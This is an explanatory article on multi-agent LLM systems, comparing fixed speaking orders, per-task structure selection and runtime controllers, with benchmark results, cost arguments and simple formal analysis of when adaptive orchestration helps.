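# Predefined versus dynamic collaboration in multi-agent LLM systems

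## Agents, turns and who decides what happens next

A multi-agent LLM system is a program in which several agents work on one task and read one another's outputs. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) with its own instructions. People build such systems to write software, answer hard questions and carry out multi-step research. In predefined collaboration, the designers organize the work beforehand by fixing the order in which agents take turns, and every task goes through the same procedure. In dynamic collaboration, the organization depends on the task or on what the agents have produced so far.

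Research has moved from predefined towards dynamic collaboration. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) describes early systems with hand-written roles and pipelines, then programs that search for a good structure before execution, and most recently controllers that decide what happens next at every step. It is less clear whether the added freedom is worthwhile.

### From one model to several agents

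A language model turns text into text. It retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to include any necessary information about earlier work in each new input. One model can therefore fill several roles. For example, a program can call it first as a planner, with instructions to break a request into steps, and then as a programmer, with instructions to write code for those steps.

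In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of a model, tools and instructions. Tools are outside functions that the model can invoke, such as a web search or a program that runs code. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a triple $(m, r, t)$ of model, reasoning pattern and tools. Changing any of the three makes it a different agent. The model that runs an agent is its backbone model, and a team may share one backbone or mix several.

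Agents also differ in memory. Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, gave each agent a role, an individual memory and access to tools, but noted that designers often prefer an agent without memory when a task needs an unbiased view. For example, a tester that has never seen the programmer's reasoning has to judge the code by itself, as a tester should.

A turn is one activation of one agent. The program assembles an input from the agent's instructions, the task and the earlier outputs the agent is allowed to see. The model then generates a reply, sometimes stopping to call a tool and read the result, and the program stores the reply where later agents can find it. For example, when the tester takes a turn, it receives the code, runs it and returns a line such as "crashes on an empty list". The program adds this line to the state, which is everything known at a given moment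 of a run: the task, the outputs so far and any tool results.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, divides the cycle into more steps. Each agent reasons, acts, sends messages to its neighbours, takes in what has changed, stores it and revises its beliefs. The cycle may end with one more step, in which the links between the agents change. Only that last step changes how the team is organized. The earlier steps also happen in predefined systems, so what the agents write depends on what they have read even when the speaking order is fixed.

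### What any collaboration must settle

A multi-agent system needs a way to decide whether the work is finished and, if it isn't, which agent acts next, what that agent may read, and what instruction it gets. Liu and Xiong list all of these decisions except the instruction, which in their set-up is just the task.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a language model that writes a work plan for other models. In one small example, the Conductor was asked to count the subarrays of an array that contain all of its distinct elements, and it produced three short lists. The first list named the workers, model 2 and then model 0. The second gave their subtasks, which were to develop an efficient algorithm (model 2) and implement it in Python (model 0). The third specified which earlier outputs each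 could read, which was none for model 2 and all for model 0. The run ended when the plan ran out, so the length of the lists determined when it stopped.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) instead lists five decisions: when to start a new agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Starting a new agent means choosing who acts next from an open-ended list of candidates. Either another agent or a mechanical rule, such as a majority vote, can combine the results. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) uses "routing" for the choice of the next agent and "orchestration" for the whole arrangement of agents and links within which routing happens, but many papers use the two words loosely.

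The controller is whatever chooses the next agent. Papers also call it a manager, orchestrator, router, moderator or puppeteer. It can be a line of code that cycles through a list of agents, a language model that reads the conversation and picks the next agent, or a small trained network. The role can also move between agents. OpenAI distinguishes a manager, which calls the other agents as tools and keeps control throughout, from handoffs, in which the active agent passes both control and the conversation to another.

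### Three moments at which to settle it

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by whether their structure is set before deployment, after they receive the input but before they start work, or during execution. A team of a planner, a programmer and a tester can work in any of these ways.

In fixed collaboration, the designers set the turn order, the links between agents and the stopping rule before any task arrives. For example, a planner might go first, then a programmer, then a tester, after which the run stops. A request to change the label on a button would get a plan it does not need. A request for a booking page would get the same three turns, and if the tester found a fault, the run would end before the programmer could fix it.

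In per-task selection, a controller reads the request and sets the schedule before any agent starts. For the button, it schedules only the programmer and the tester. For the booking page, it predicts that the first version will need repair, so it schedules planner, programmer, tester, programmer, tester. The schedule then stays fixed, so the last two turns take place and cost money even if the first version passes every test.

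In the remaining arrangement, the controller reassesses the state after every turn. When the tester reports that bookings go wrong across time zones, the controller finds that the plan omits time zones, so it sends the work back to the planner instead of asking the programmer for another patch. It stops when the tests pass. This is runtime adaptation, in which the system changes who acts, who reads whose output, or when to stop in response to the state.

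A system can make some decisions before its agents start and others while they work. In *INFRAMIND* (2026), a planner chooses the number of agents, their roles and their links once per query. At each agent's step, a second component then picks which model runs the agent and how much reasoning it should do, based on the current server queues and the time remaining. The Conductor in its basic form writes the whole plan in advance, but Nielsen and colleagues also trained an optional version that can read the result of its plan and then either accept it or write a new plan.

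### The same thing in notation

A little notation makes the differences exact. Dang and colleagues, whose trained controller is called Puppeteer, write $S_t$ for the state at turn $t$ and $\tau$ for the task. The controller draws the next agent $a_t$ from a policy $\pi$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(S_t, \tau)$$

A policy is a rule, written or learned, that maps a state to the controller's next choice. The sign $\sim$ means that the choice may involve chance: $\pi$ assigns each agent a probability, and the controller draws accordingly. The chosen agent produces an output $o_t$ from its share of the state, and an update rule $\Phi$ adds the output to what was known:

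$$S_{t+1} = \Phi(S_t, o_t)$$

Then the controller chooses again. The loop ends when the controller picks an agent whose only function is to end the run, or when the budget runs out. A final rule then combines the outputs into one answer. Each choice depends on earlier steps only through the current state. This does no harm if the state holds the full record of the run, but it may do considerable harm if the state is a summary that leaves something out.

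A fixed order is the special case in which only the turn number matters. Let $g(1)$ be the planner, $g(2)$ the programmer, $g(3)$ the tester and $g(4)$ the signal to stop. The policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid S_t, \tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = g(t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The state and the task appear on the left-hand side, but the right-hand side does not depend on them. In per-task selection the schedule becomes $g(\tau, t)$, so the order varies by task, but within a task it depends only on the turn number. Runtime adaptation covers the remaining cases, in which the choice of agent depends on $S_t$. One can check for this by comparing two runs on the same task at the same turn, one with code that passes its tests and one with code that fails. If the controller would call each agent with the same probability in both runs, and this holds at every turn, then the turn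 order does not adapt at runtime, however elaborate the controller is.

This check conflicts with one common usage. Yue and colleagues class a branch such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" as static, because the designers wrote it into the template before deployment. Under the notation, the same branch is a small runtime adaptation, because what happens next depends on the state. Both classifications are defensible, but when a rule was written is a poor guide to how the system behaves. A learned controller's weights are also frozen before the task arrives, yet it is not usually called static for that reason. A hand-written branch does differ from a learned controller in range, since it covers only the failures its author thought of.

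So far $\pi$ chooses only an agent. Liu and Xiong widen the choice to a pair $(j, \mathcal{E})$, where $j$ is the worker to call and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of earlier outputs it may read, and they also add the option to stop. With $M$ workers and $k$ outputs so far, the controller has $M \cdot 2^k + 1$ options, because each earlier output is either shown or withheld. Three workers and two outputs give 13 options, and three workers and five outputs give 97. These counts exclude the instructions to the worker, which can be written in a practically unlimited number of ways. Fixing choices in advance is appealing partly because it removes most of these options.

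### The communication graph

In a communication graph, each point is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means the second sees the first's output. Many papers call this graph the topology. In a chain, each agent sees only the output of the agent before it. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others. In a fully connected graph, every agent sees every other agent's output.

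A sequence of turns can be redrawn as a graph, so papers that choose speakers and papers that design graphs are more closely related than they may look. For example, suppose the agents in a run act in the order planner, programmer, tester, programmer, tester, and each reads only the output just before its own. Drawing each turn as a point gives a line of five points. Merging the turns that belong to the same agent leaves three points, with arrows from planner to programmer, from programmer to tester, and from tester back to programmer. The last two arrows form a cycle, which makes the repair loop visible. Dang and colleagues call this merging step folding, and the reverse unfolding.

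The speaking order does not fully determine the graph's arrows, so drawing them also requires a record of who read what. For example, if the tester also reads the plan, the graph gains an arrow from planner to tester, but the speaking order stays the same. Folding a run into a graph also loses information, since a run with two rounds of repair produces the same graph as a run with ten.

Conversely, one can turn any graph without cycles into a sequence by placing each agent after all the agents it reads. Two agents that do not read each other can go in either order or work at the same time. A graph with a cycle needs repeated turns and a rule for when to leave the loop. Dang and colleagues preferred sequences for a practical reason. Ten agents allow $2^{90}$ possible sets of arrows, more than $10^{27}$, and no search could try them all. A controller that picks one agent at a time chooses among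 only ten candidates per turn and builds the graph as it goes.

A graph of agents is too coarse when agents start other agents and run in parallel, so Zhang uses events as the nodes, such as a message, a tool call or the launch of a new agent. Arrows show which events depended on which. If the team never changes and the events happen one after another, this event graph becomes an ordinary sequence. Yue and colleagues warn that "graph" can mean the reusable template, the structure that one particular run used, or, loosely, the log of what happened. For example, a template may allow a repair loop that a given run never enters.

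### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for dynamic collaboration tend to run together three claims:

1. Several agents beat one.
2. The right structure differs from task to task.
3. Changing the structure during a task helps.

Each claim needs a different comparison. To show that several agents beat one, a study needs to compare the team with a single agent that has the same backbone model and tools, and both must use the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and for which providers charge) or make the same number of calls. This is an equal-cost comparison. To show that the right structure differs from task to task, a study needs to compare a system that picks a structure for each task with the single structure that performs best across all of them. To show that changes during a task help, it needs to compare a controller that can revise its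 choices with one that must keep its opening choice, using the same agents and the same budget.

The claims are logically independent. The best structure may differ between tasks but be clear from the request, in which case choosing once is enough and reconsidering after each turn only adds computation. A controller that adapts during the run may outperform every fixed team but still do worse than one good agent working alone. The fact that different tasks favour different structures also doesn't mean that any controller can identify which kind of task it has been given.

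Nielsen and colleagues report that the Conductor averages 77.27 across seven benchmarks, against 74.78 for GPT-5, the strongest individual model in its pool. This is evidence that a coordinated team can beat its best member, though the comparison does not hold spending equal. They also make a fairer comparison, with single agents that revise their answers over up to five attempts. Neither the score nor the gap over GPT-5 is evidence for changing structure during a task, because the basic Conductor finishes its plan before the first worker starts. Dang and colleagues compare their runtime controller with single models, a team with a fixed graph, and the same controller before training. The last comparison isolates the value of training, but it cannot measure the value of choosing agents during the run, because both versions of the controller do that.

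Extra computation is the usual confounder. A system that can call another agent at any point will often call more agents, and Yue and colleagues observe that if a paper reports only final scores, readers can't tell whether an apparent gain comes from a better workflow, more compute or hidden retries. OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can out of a single agent before adding others. This is practical advice, not experimental evidence, but it sensibly puts the burden of proof on those adding agents. They have to justify the team's additional calls, as well as any further calls made by a controller that reorganizes the team.

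## What a fixed speaking order cannot do, and what it does well

Designers who fix the speaking order still have choices to make. Most research on these choices concerns discussions, in which several agents propose answers to the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own.

### Four standard formats

In *Exchange-of-Thought*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) borrowed four discussion formats from computer network layouts and named them memory, relay, report and debate. In their version, all agents write at the same time, and each reads what some of the others wrote in the previous round. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) turned the formats into speaking orders for three agents that take turns. In the table, a round is one pass through the order, and the last column gives the average number of messages before Becker's agents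 agreed on an answer.

| Format | Order within a round | Who reads whom | Messages to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1, 2, 3 | Everyone reads everything | 4.79 |
| Relay | 1, 2, 3 | Each message goes only to the next agent | 7.00 |
| Report | 1, then 2 and 3 | Agent 1 reads all; 2 and 3 exchange messages only with 1 | 5.23 |
| Debate | 1, then 2, 3, 2, 3 | Agent 1's message goes to all; 2 and 3 otherwise read each other | 7.58 |

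In memory, all agents share a record of the discussion. In report, one agent consults the other two separately. In debate, the other two argue back and forth before the first agent speaks again. Yin and colleagues' version of debate differs slightly from the other version in that the first agent reads the other two agents' messages but sends nothing back to them.

Visibility affects the amount of computation because a model has to process everything it reads. Yin and colleagues counted the messages that $n$ agents read per round, including each agent's own previous message. The totals are $n^2$ for memory, $3n-2$ for report, $2n$ for relay and $7(n-1)/2$ for debate. With three agents the formats hardly differ, at 9, 7, 6 and 7 messages. With seven agents the totals are 49, 19, 14 and 21. Relay requires the least reading but spreads information slowly, since with seven agents a message needs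 six passes to reach the agent just before its author in the order.

### How the formats performed in 2024

Becker compared the four formats against a single model that wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The agents were three copies of Llama-3-70B, each given an expert role that the same model had generated for that example. During the first five rounds, a discussion ended only when all three agents agreed on a draft. After that a majority was enough, and if there was still no majority after seven rounds, the program took the latest draft. The models are old and the scores are outdated, but the experiment held the agents constant while it varied the format.

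| Task | Single model | Memory | Relay | Report | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 41.2 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| Summarizing news (XSum) | 20.7 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 36.6 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 49.3 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 56.9 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
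| Ethical questions (Simple Ethical Questions) | 80.7 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 81.9 |

The last two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the others give overlap with a reference text. Discussion raised scores on the two multiple-choice tasks but made no difference or lowered them on the rest. The gains don't show that three agents would outperform one given equal compute, because the team made several times as many calls as the single model.

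Most differences between the formats were smaller than the variation across Becker's five runs. Debate's lead in translation is an exception, and report's lead on the ethical questions may be another, though each run included only 115 of those questions. The cleanest comparison is between memory and relay, which share a speaking order and differ only in which messages each agent can read. Relay's tighter restrictions made discussions longer, with almost 50% more messages needed to reach agreement, but the two formats' scores were close on every task.

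### Problem drift

In translation, the teams scored up to 11.7 points lower than the single model. Becker attributes this to problem drift, in which agents move away from the task as they talk. A team might have a good translation after a few messages, but the experts kept adding preferences and sometimes gave several alternatives instead of one answer.

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg et al., 2025) defines drift in a way that can be measured. Let $v_r$ be the score, from 0 to 1, of the team's answer after round $r$. A discussion drifts over a stretch of rounds if the changes in score, $v_r - v_{r-1}$, add up to a negative number. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so drift means that the answer scores lower at the end of the stretch than at the start.

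In one study, three Llama-3.1-70B agents discussed examples from ten datasets for seven rounds. On all ten, more discussions ended below their first-round score than above it. In translation, 69.9% got worse and 13.2% got better. On StrategyQA, 5.8% got worse, 3.7% got better, and the rest ended with their first-round score. The translation figure overstates the problem because any rewording that slightly lowers the similarity score counts as drift, whereas drift on a multiple-choice question means that the team gave up a correct answer.

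Eight human experts read 170 drifting discussions and found that the most common problems were a lack of progress (35% of cases), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%). Becker and colleagues then had a judge model compare the answers from successive rounds. When the judge detected a decline, a fourth agent joined in with advice on improving the discussion. This reduced the number of drifting discussions by 31%. It is a small runtime adaptation, since the fourth agent speaks only when the judge detects a decline.

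A fixed number of rounds keeps agents talking even when they started with the right answer, and this can make their final answer worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put ten line-ups of three small models through two rounds of debate on three benchmarks, and compared the majority vote afterwards with a vote on the agents' initial answers. The later vote was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, came from one Llama-3.1-8B and two Mistral-7B agents on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects.

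### Harder questions, longer discussions

Becker's agents could stop early, so the length of their discussion varied by question. To check whether length tracked difficulty, Becker grouped the questions by the number of rounds the team needed and compared the single model's accuracy across the groups. On StrategyQA, the single model got 57.8% right where the team agreed in one round, but 44.6% where the team took four or more. The team therefore spent more time on questions that were harder for the single model, and it did better than the single model on the longest-discussed group, getting 69.1% right.

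On the ethical questions, longer discussions did not improve the team's accuracy. It fell from 93.5% on questions with the shortest discussions to 47.1% on those with the longest, while the single model's accuracy fell only from 82.9% to 76.5%. These figures come from a single run, and few questions had long discussions because most ended within three rounds.

Becker describes this as adapting to the complexity of a problem. A stopping rule adjusts the length of the discussion based on the agents' agreement, but the speaking order stays fixed. Even if the third agent is the only one that can answer the question, it has to wait for the first two in every round.

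### How common fixed arrangements still are

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), covers 151 debate systems from 141 studies. The links between agents stay the same throughout the debate in 88.7% of the systems and change in 9.9%. Agents speak one after another in 42.4%, all at once in 47.0%, and in a mixture of the two in 8.0%.

The survey does not count fixed speaking orders separately, and its sequential group includes a few systems that shuffle the order or let a coordinator pick the next speaker. But only 17.2% of all the systems have a leader that manages the discussion, so a set routine is the norm. The search for studies ended in July 2025 and left out teams whose agents only pass work along, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester.

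Motger and colleagues also found that researchers seldom control for speaking order, even though early speakers may sway later ones. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this influence with teams of one stronger and two weaker models, in ten pairings. Each team debated each of about 800 multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. They varied only whether the stronger model spoke first or last.

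Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models would have given different answers on their own and the team settled on one of the two. The team chose the strong model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The team's accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4% respectively. A fixed order therefore affects how much influence each agent has, even if every agent speaks equally often.

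The effect of speaking order does not always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a test of all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. The first speaker shifted all the agents' attitudes towards its own side in the early rounds, but the difference between orders had largely disappeared by the closing remarks.

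If designers know which model is stronger, they can put it first and leave it there, so neither result by itself is an argument for runtime adaptation. Xu and colleagues also recovered 1.6 points of accuracy without changing the order, by instructing the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. A fixed order works poorly when the best speaker depends on the question or on what has happened so far.

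### Why the best adaptive policy cannot be worse

In principle, a controller that can read the state has nothing to lose. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average result of a policy $\pi$, given certain agents and a limit on the number of turns, and leave aside what the controller itself costs. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that may use the state, and $F$ the set of fixed orders. Since a fixed order is simply a policy that uses only the turn number, every member of $F$ also belongs to $\Pi$, and the best member of the larger set is at least as good as the best member of the smaller one:

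$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in F} V(\pi)$$

The best fixed order does as well as the best adaptive policy if, at each turn, the agent it names has the highest $Q(s,a)$ in every state $s$ that the order can lead to. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of calling agent $a$ in state $s$ and making the best possible choices from then on. If the order can lead to even one state in which another agent has a higher $Q$, the best adaptive policy does strictly better.

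For example, suppose a tester always follows a programmer. If testing is the best next step whether the code is good or bad, a controller cannot improve on the fixed order at that point. It can help after the test, because good code needs no more work and bad code needs a repair. On any single task, the first turn always starts from the same state, the task itself, so choosing the next speaker based on the state can help only from the second turn on. If the team handles a variety of tasks, the best first speaker may differ too.

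This argument concerns the best policy in $\Pi$, which nobody has. An actual controller is just one member of $\Pi$, which also contains bad policies, so it can do worse than a sensible fixed order. The inequality doesn't show how often this happens. If the tester reports only "failed", even the best policy may lack the information to choose the right agent for the repair.

### A repair with two candidates

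To see how accurate a controller has to be, suppose a test has failed and the task needs one of two repairers, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The right repairer always succeeds, and the wrong one changes nothing.

With one turn left, the best fixed order calls A and succeeds 60% of the time. A controller that picks the right repairer with probability $q$ also succeeds with probability $q$, so it does better only if $q$ is above 0.6. A controller that chooses without using the test report, picking A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time to match how often each is the right repairer, succeeds with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, which is worse than always calling A.

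With two turns left and a rule to stop on success, both approaches always finish the repair, and the only question is how long they take. The fixed order tries A and then, if necessary, B. Its average number of turns is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$$

The controller needs one turn if its first choice is right and two if it is wrong, which averages $q + 2(1-q) = 2 - q$. It also has a cost of its own, $c$, which we can measure in turns. The controller wins only if

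$$2 - q + c < 1.4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.6 + c$$

If consulting the controller takes a tenth of a turn, the controller has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat a fixed order. If consulting it takes 0.4 turns or more, it cannot beat a fixed order even if it is always right. A large language model that rereads the whole record before each choice could easily take that long.

Without stopping on success, the fixed order would always take two turns. The stopping rule saves 0.6 turns on average, and a perfect controller with no overhead would save only another 0.4.

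A controller can be less accurate and still save turns when there are more candidates. With ten equally likely repairers and enough turns to try them all, a fixed order takes 5.5 turns on average. Suppose a controller picks the first repairer and, if that fails, the program tries the other nine in a set order. The average is then $6 - 5q + c$ turns, which is lower than 5.5 if $q > 0.1 + c/5$. Even a controller that uses a full turn to choose only has to be right more than 30% of the time. Choosing at runtime therefore helps most when many agents could plausibly come next and the state gives some clue about which one should.

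The example assumes that a wrong repair does no damage. Evidence on problem drift suggests this is optimistic, at least for discussions, where an unnecessary contribution can spoil a good answer. If the wrong repairer can break working code, a second attempt may not be enough to complete the task, so choosing the right repairer first matters more.

### What predictability buys

The clearest advantage of a fixed order is its predictable cost. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, three agents each spoke once in each of four rounds, so every debate produced twelve messages. Messages may vary in length, but a developer can still estimate the bill in advance. Under Becker's stopping rule, a memory discussion averaged under five messages but could run to 21. This lowers the average bill but makes the bill for any one task harder to predict.

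Fixed rules also make runs easier to repeat. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) applies this idea to questions with a definite answer. One model splits each question into three sub-questions, such as checking a concept or eliminating options. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok-2 each analyse one sub-question, and a merging model reads the three analyses and gives the final answer. The steps are the same for every question. The models run at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their replies. If an agent fails, the system logs the failure and merges the remaining analyses.

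Repeatable rules guarantee that the same kind of question goes through the same steps, but not that the outputs will be identical. Zhou and Chan acknowledge that models on a provider's servers can change between runs, even with the same settings.

ORCH's accuracy results are less persuasive than its design. It scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while the best of its models scored 44.0% alone and GPT-4o-mini scored only 27.7%. But Wynn and colleagues measured 93.2% for GPT-4o-mini alone on a sample of the same benchmark. The single models in the ORCH experiment were evidently performing far below their ability, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from a weak baseline. ORCH also took about 11 seconds per problem, while a single model took roughly one second.

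A comparison within ORCH is more informative because both versions use the same agents. Zhou and Chan added a router that tracks each model's accuracy, speed, cost and reliability to choose which model splits the question and which merges the analyses. On 300 MMLU questions, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.0%. The adaptive version correctly answered 15 questions that the fixed version got wrong, and the reverse happened on 13, so the difference could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.71$). On the harder MMLU-Pro, the gain was two points, also not statistically significant, and the router made both tests slightly slower. Because the router learns between questions and needs the correct answers to do so, this comparison does not test adaptation during a run. It does show that a plausible adaptive component can add complexity without a measurable benefit.

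The remaining advantage of a fixed order is that it is easier to audit. When every run has the same steps, someone investigating a wrong answer can check the sub-questions, the analyses and the merge. With a controller, they also have to work out why it called each agent. Even a controller that follows its rule strictly may choose a different next agent because of a small difference in one agent's wording, and that choice changes the rest of the run. Under a fixed order, the same difference can affect what later agents write but not which agents speak.

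Zhou and Chan have in mind fields such as medicine and finance, where people may need to reconstruct a decision long afterwards. They still recommend human oversight in these fields, because a system that follows its rules perfectly can give a confident but wrong answer.

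## Choosing the structure once for each task, before work starts

Per-task selection is the main alternative to runtime adaptation. A selector reads the request and picks a structure, which then stays fixed while the agents work. This addresses the objection that no single structure suits every task. It also keeps much of the predictability of fixed rules, because developers know the turn order and can estimate the cost before the first agent starts.

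The earlier argument about best policies extends to this case. Let $P$ be the set of policies whose schedule may depend on the task but not on anything that happens during the run. Every fixed order in $F$ belongs to $P$, and every member of $P$ belongs to $\Pi$, so if $V$ averages over a mix of tasks,

$$\max_{\pi \in F} V(\pi) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi \in P} V(\pi) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)$$

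Choosing a structure for each task ($P$) is better than using one structure for every task ($F$) only if different tasks need different structures. Allowing the structure to change during the run ($\Pi$) helps further only if useful information emerges that was not in the request.

### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much the best structure varies. They ran nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, the newest from 2025, as single agents and in four kinds of team:

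- In an independent team, three agents work separately and the program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and checks the results, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents write to each other.

Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations, each a combination of model, structure and benchmark. All six benchmarks require agents to use tools over several steps. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate for two of the teams. For example, +80.8% means the rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

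| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
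| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents without considering the task would have brought no improvement on average.

Judging by the run logs, finance and crafting probably came out so differently because only the finance work divided into useful separate tasks. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

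Across the five benchmarks other than Terminal-Bench, the decentralized team is the best structure to use throughout, averaging 48.9%. Choosing the best structure for each benchmark with hindsight raises the average to 54.6%, so a perfect selector would add roughly six points. Most of this gain comes from PlanCraft, where a single agent does best, so a selector would benefit most here from learning when not to use a team.

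Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same tools and prompts and report matching their budgets at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the budgets look only partly matched. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 45 in total. The single agent also achieved five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid team, with a similar success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams did use more computation, their losses are stronger evidence against them, but their gains may be partly due to the extra computation.

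### Predicting the best structure

From these data, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchange. Let $p$ be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

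$$0.040 - 0.236\,p$$

This reaches zero at $p \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the equation predicts that more agents make the result worse, because a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead.

The 45% threshold is a useful rule of thumb, but its statistical support is weaker than the basic analysis suggests. The coefficient of −0.236 has a p-value of 0.004 in that analysis, but 0.105 after accounting for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark. The separate term for single-agent success remains significant, but it only means that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams. The rule has some direct support from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it matched the results in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On WorkBench, however, decentralized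 teams did slightly better than the single agent even though the single agent scored well above 45%.

Kim and colleagues also used the run logs to estimate error amplification, or how much extra work coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1. Independent teams reached 17.2 and centralized teams 4.4, a difference the researchers attribute to the orchestrator catching mistakes before they enter the final answer. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once the equation included the other measures.

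The equation explains 37.3% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting ($R^2 = 0.373$). A much simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

Choosing among five structures is easier than predicting exact scores. The equation correctly identified the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a version that uses only the model's ability. But these configurations came from benchmarks that had been used to fit the equation. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all of them, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team was best every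 time. Such a selector probably needs refitting whenever the models change.

Every structure in the study stayed fixed during the run. An orchestrator could ask for different work in the next round, but a team that started badly could not drop its orchestrator, begin a debate or hand the task to a single agent. The results are therefore evidence about whether different tasks need different structures, but not about whether changing the structure partway through a task would help.

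### Routing on dependencies between subtasks

PlanCraft and Finance Agent differ in whether agents can do the parts of a task separately, so a selector might check that first. *AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) bases its selector on a dependency graph of subtasks, where an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second has to wait for the first.

A language model first splits the request into subtasks and labels how much context each one needs from those before it. The program converts the labels into numbers: 0 for none, 0.3 for weak, 0.7 for strong and 1 for critical. It then calculates the graph's width, which is the largest number of subtasks that can run without waiting for each other, and its coupling, which is the average of the numbers on the arrows. The program goes through these rules and stops at the first that applies:

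1. If there are no arrows, run all the subtasks in parallel.
2. If the width is 1, run them one after another.
3. If the coupling is above 0.6 and there are more than five subtasks, put a lead agent in charge.
4. If the width is more than half the number of subtasks and the coupling is at most 0.6, run them all in parallel.
5. Otherwise, sort the subtasks into layers, and run each layer in parallel once the previous one is done.

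For example, fixing a bug might involve finding the faulty file, studying the surrounding code, writing a patch and testing it. The patch depends strongly on the file and weakly on the surrounding code, and the test depends strongly on the patch, so the coupling is $(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 \approx 0.57$. The width is 2, exactly half the number of subtasks, which is not enough for rule 4, so the program uses layers. One agent finds the file while another studies the code, then one agent writes the patch, and then one tests it.

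AdaptOrch also adapts a little at runtime. If the agents' outputs conflict and an arbiter cannot reconcile them, the program raises its coupling estimate by 0.2 and reapplies the rules, which may lead to a different structure.

Yu tested the system with five small models, mostly from 2024, so the absolute scores are dated. It solved 52.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 42.8% for the best single model. On this and two question-answering benchmarks, its relative gain over the best single model was 12% to 23%. In the abstract, Yu describes this as a gain over fixed structures, but the gain over the best fixed system on each benchmark was only 5% to 9%. Running a single model repeatedly and taking a vote among its answers, with about as many tokens, scored within about a point of the system on all three benchmarks.

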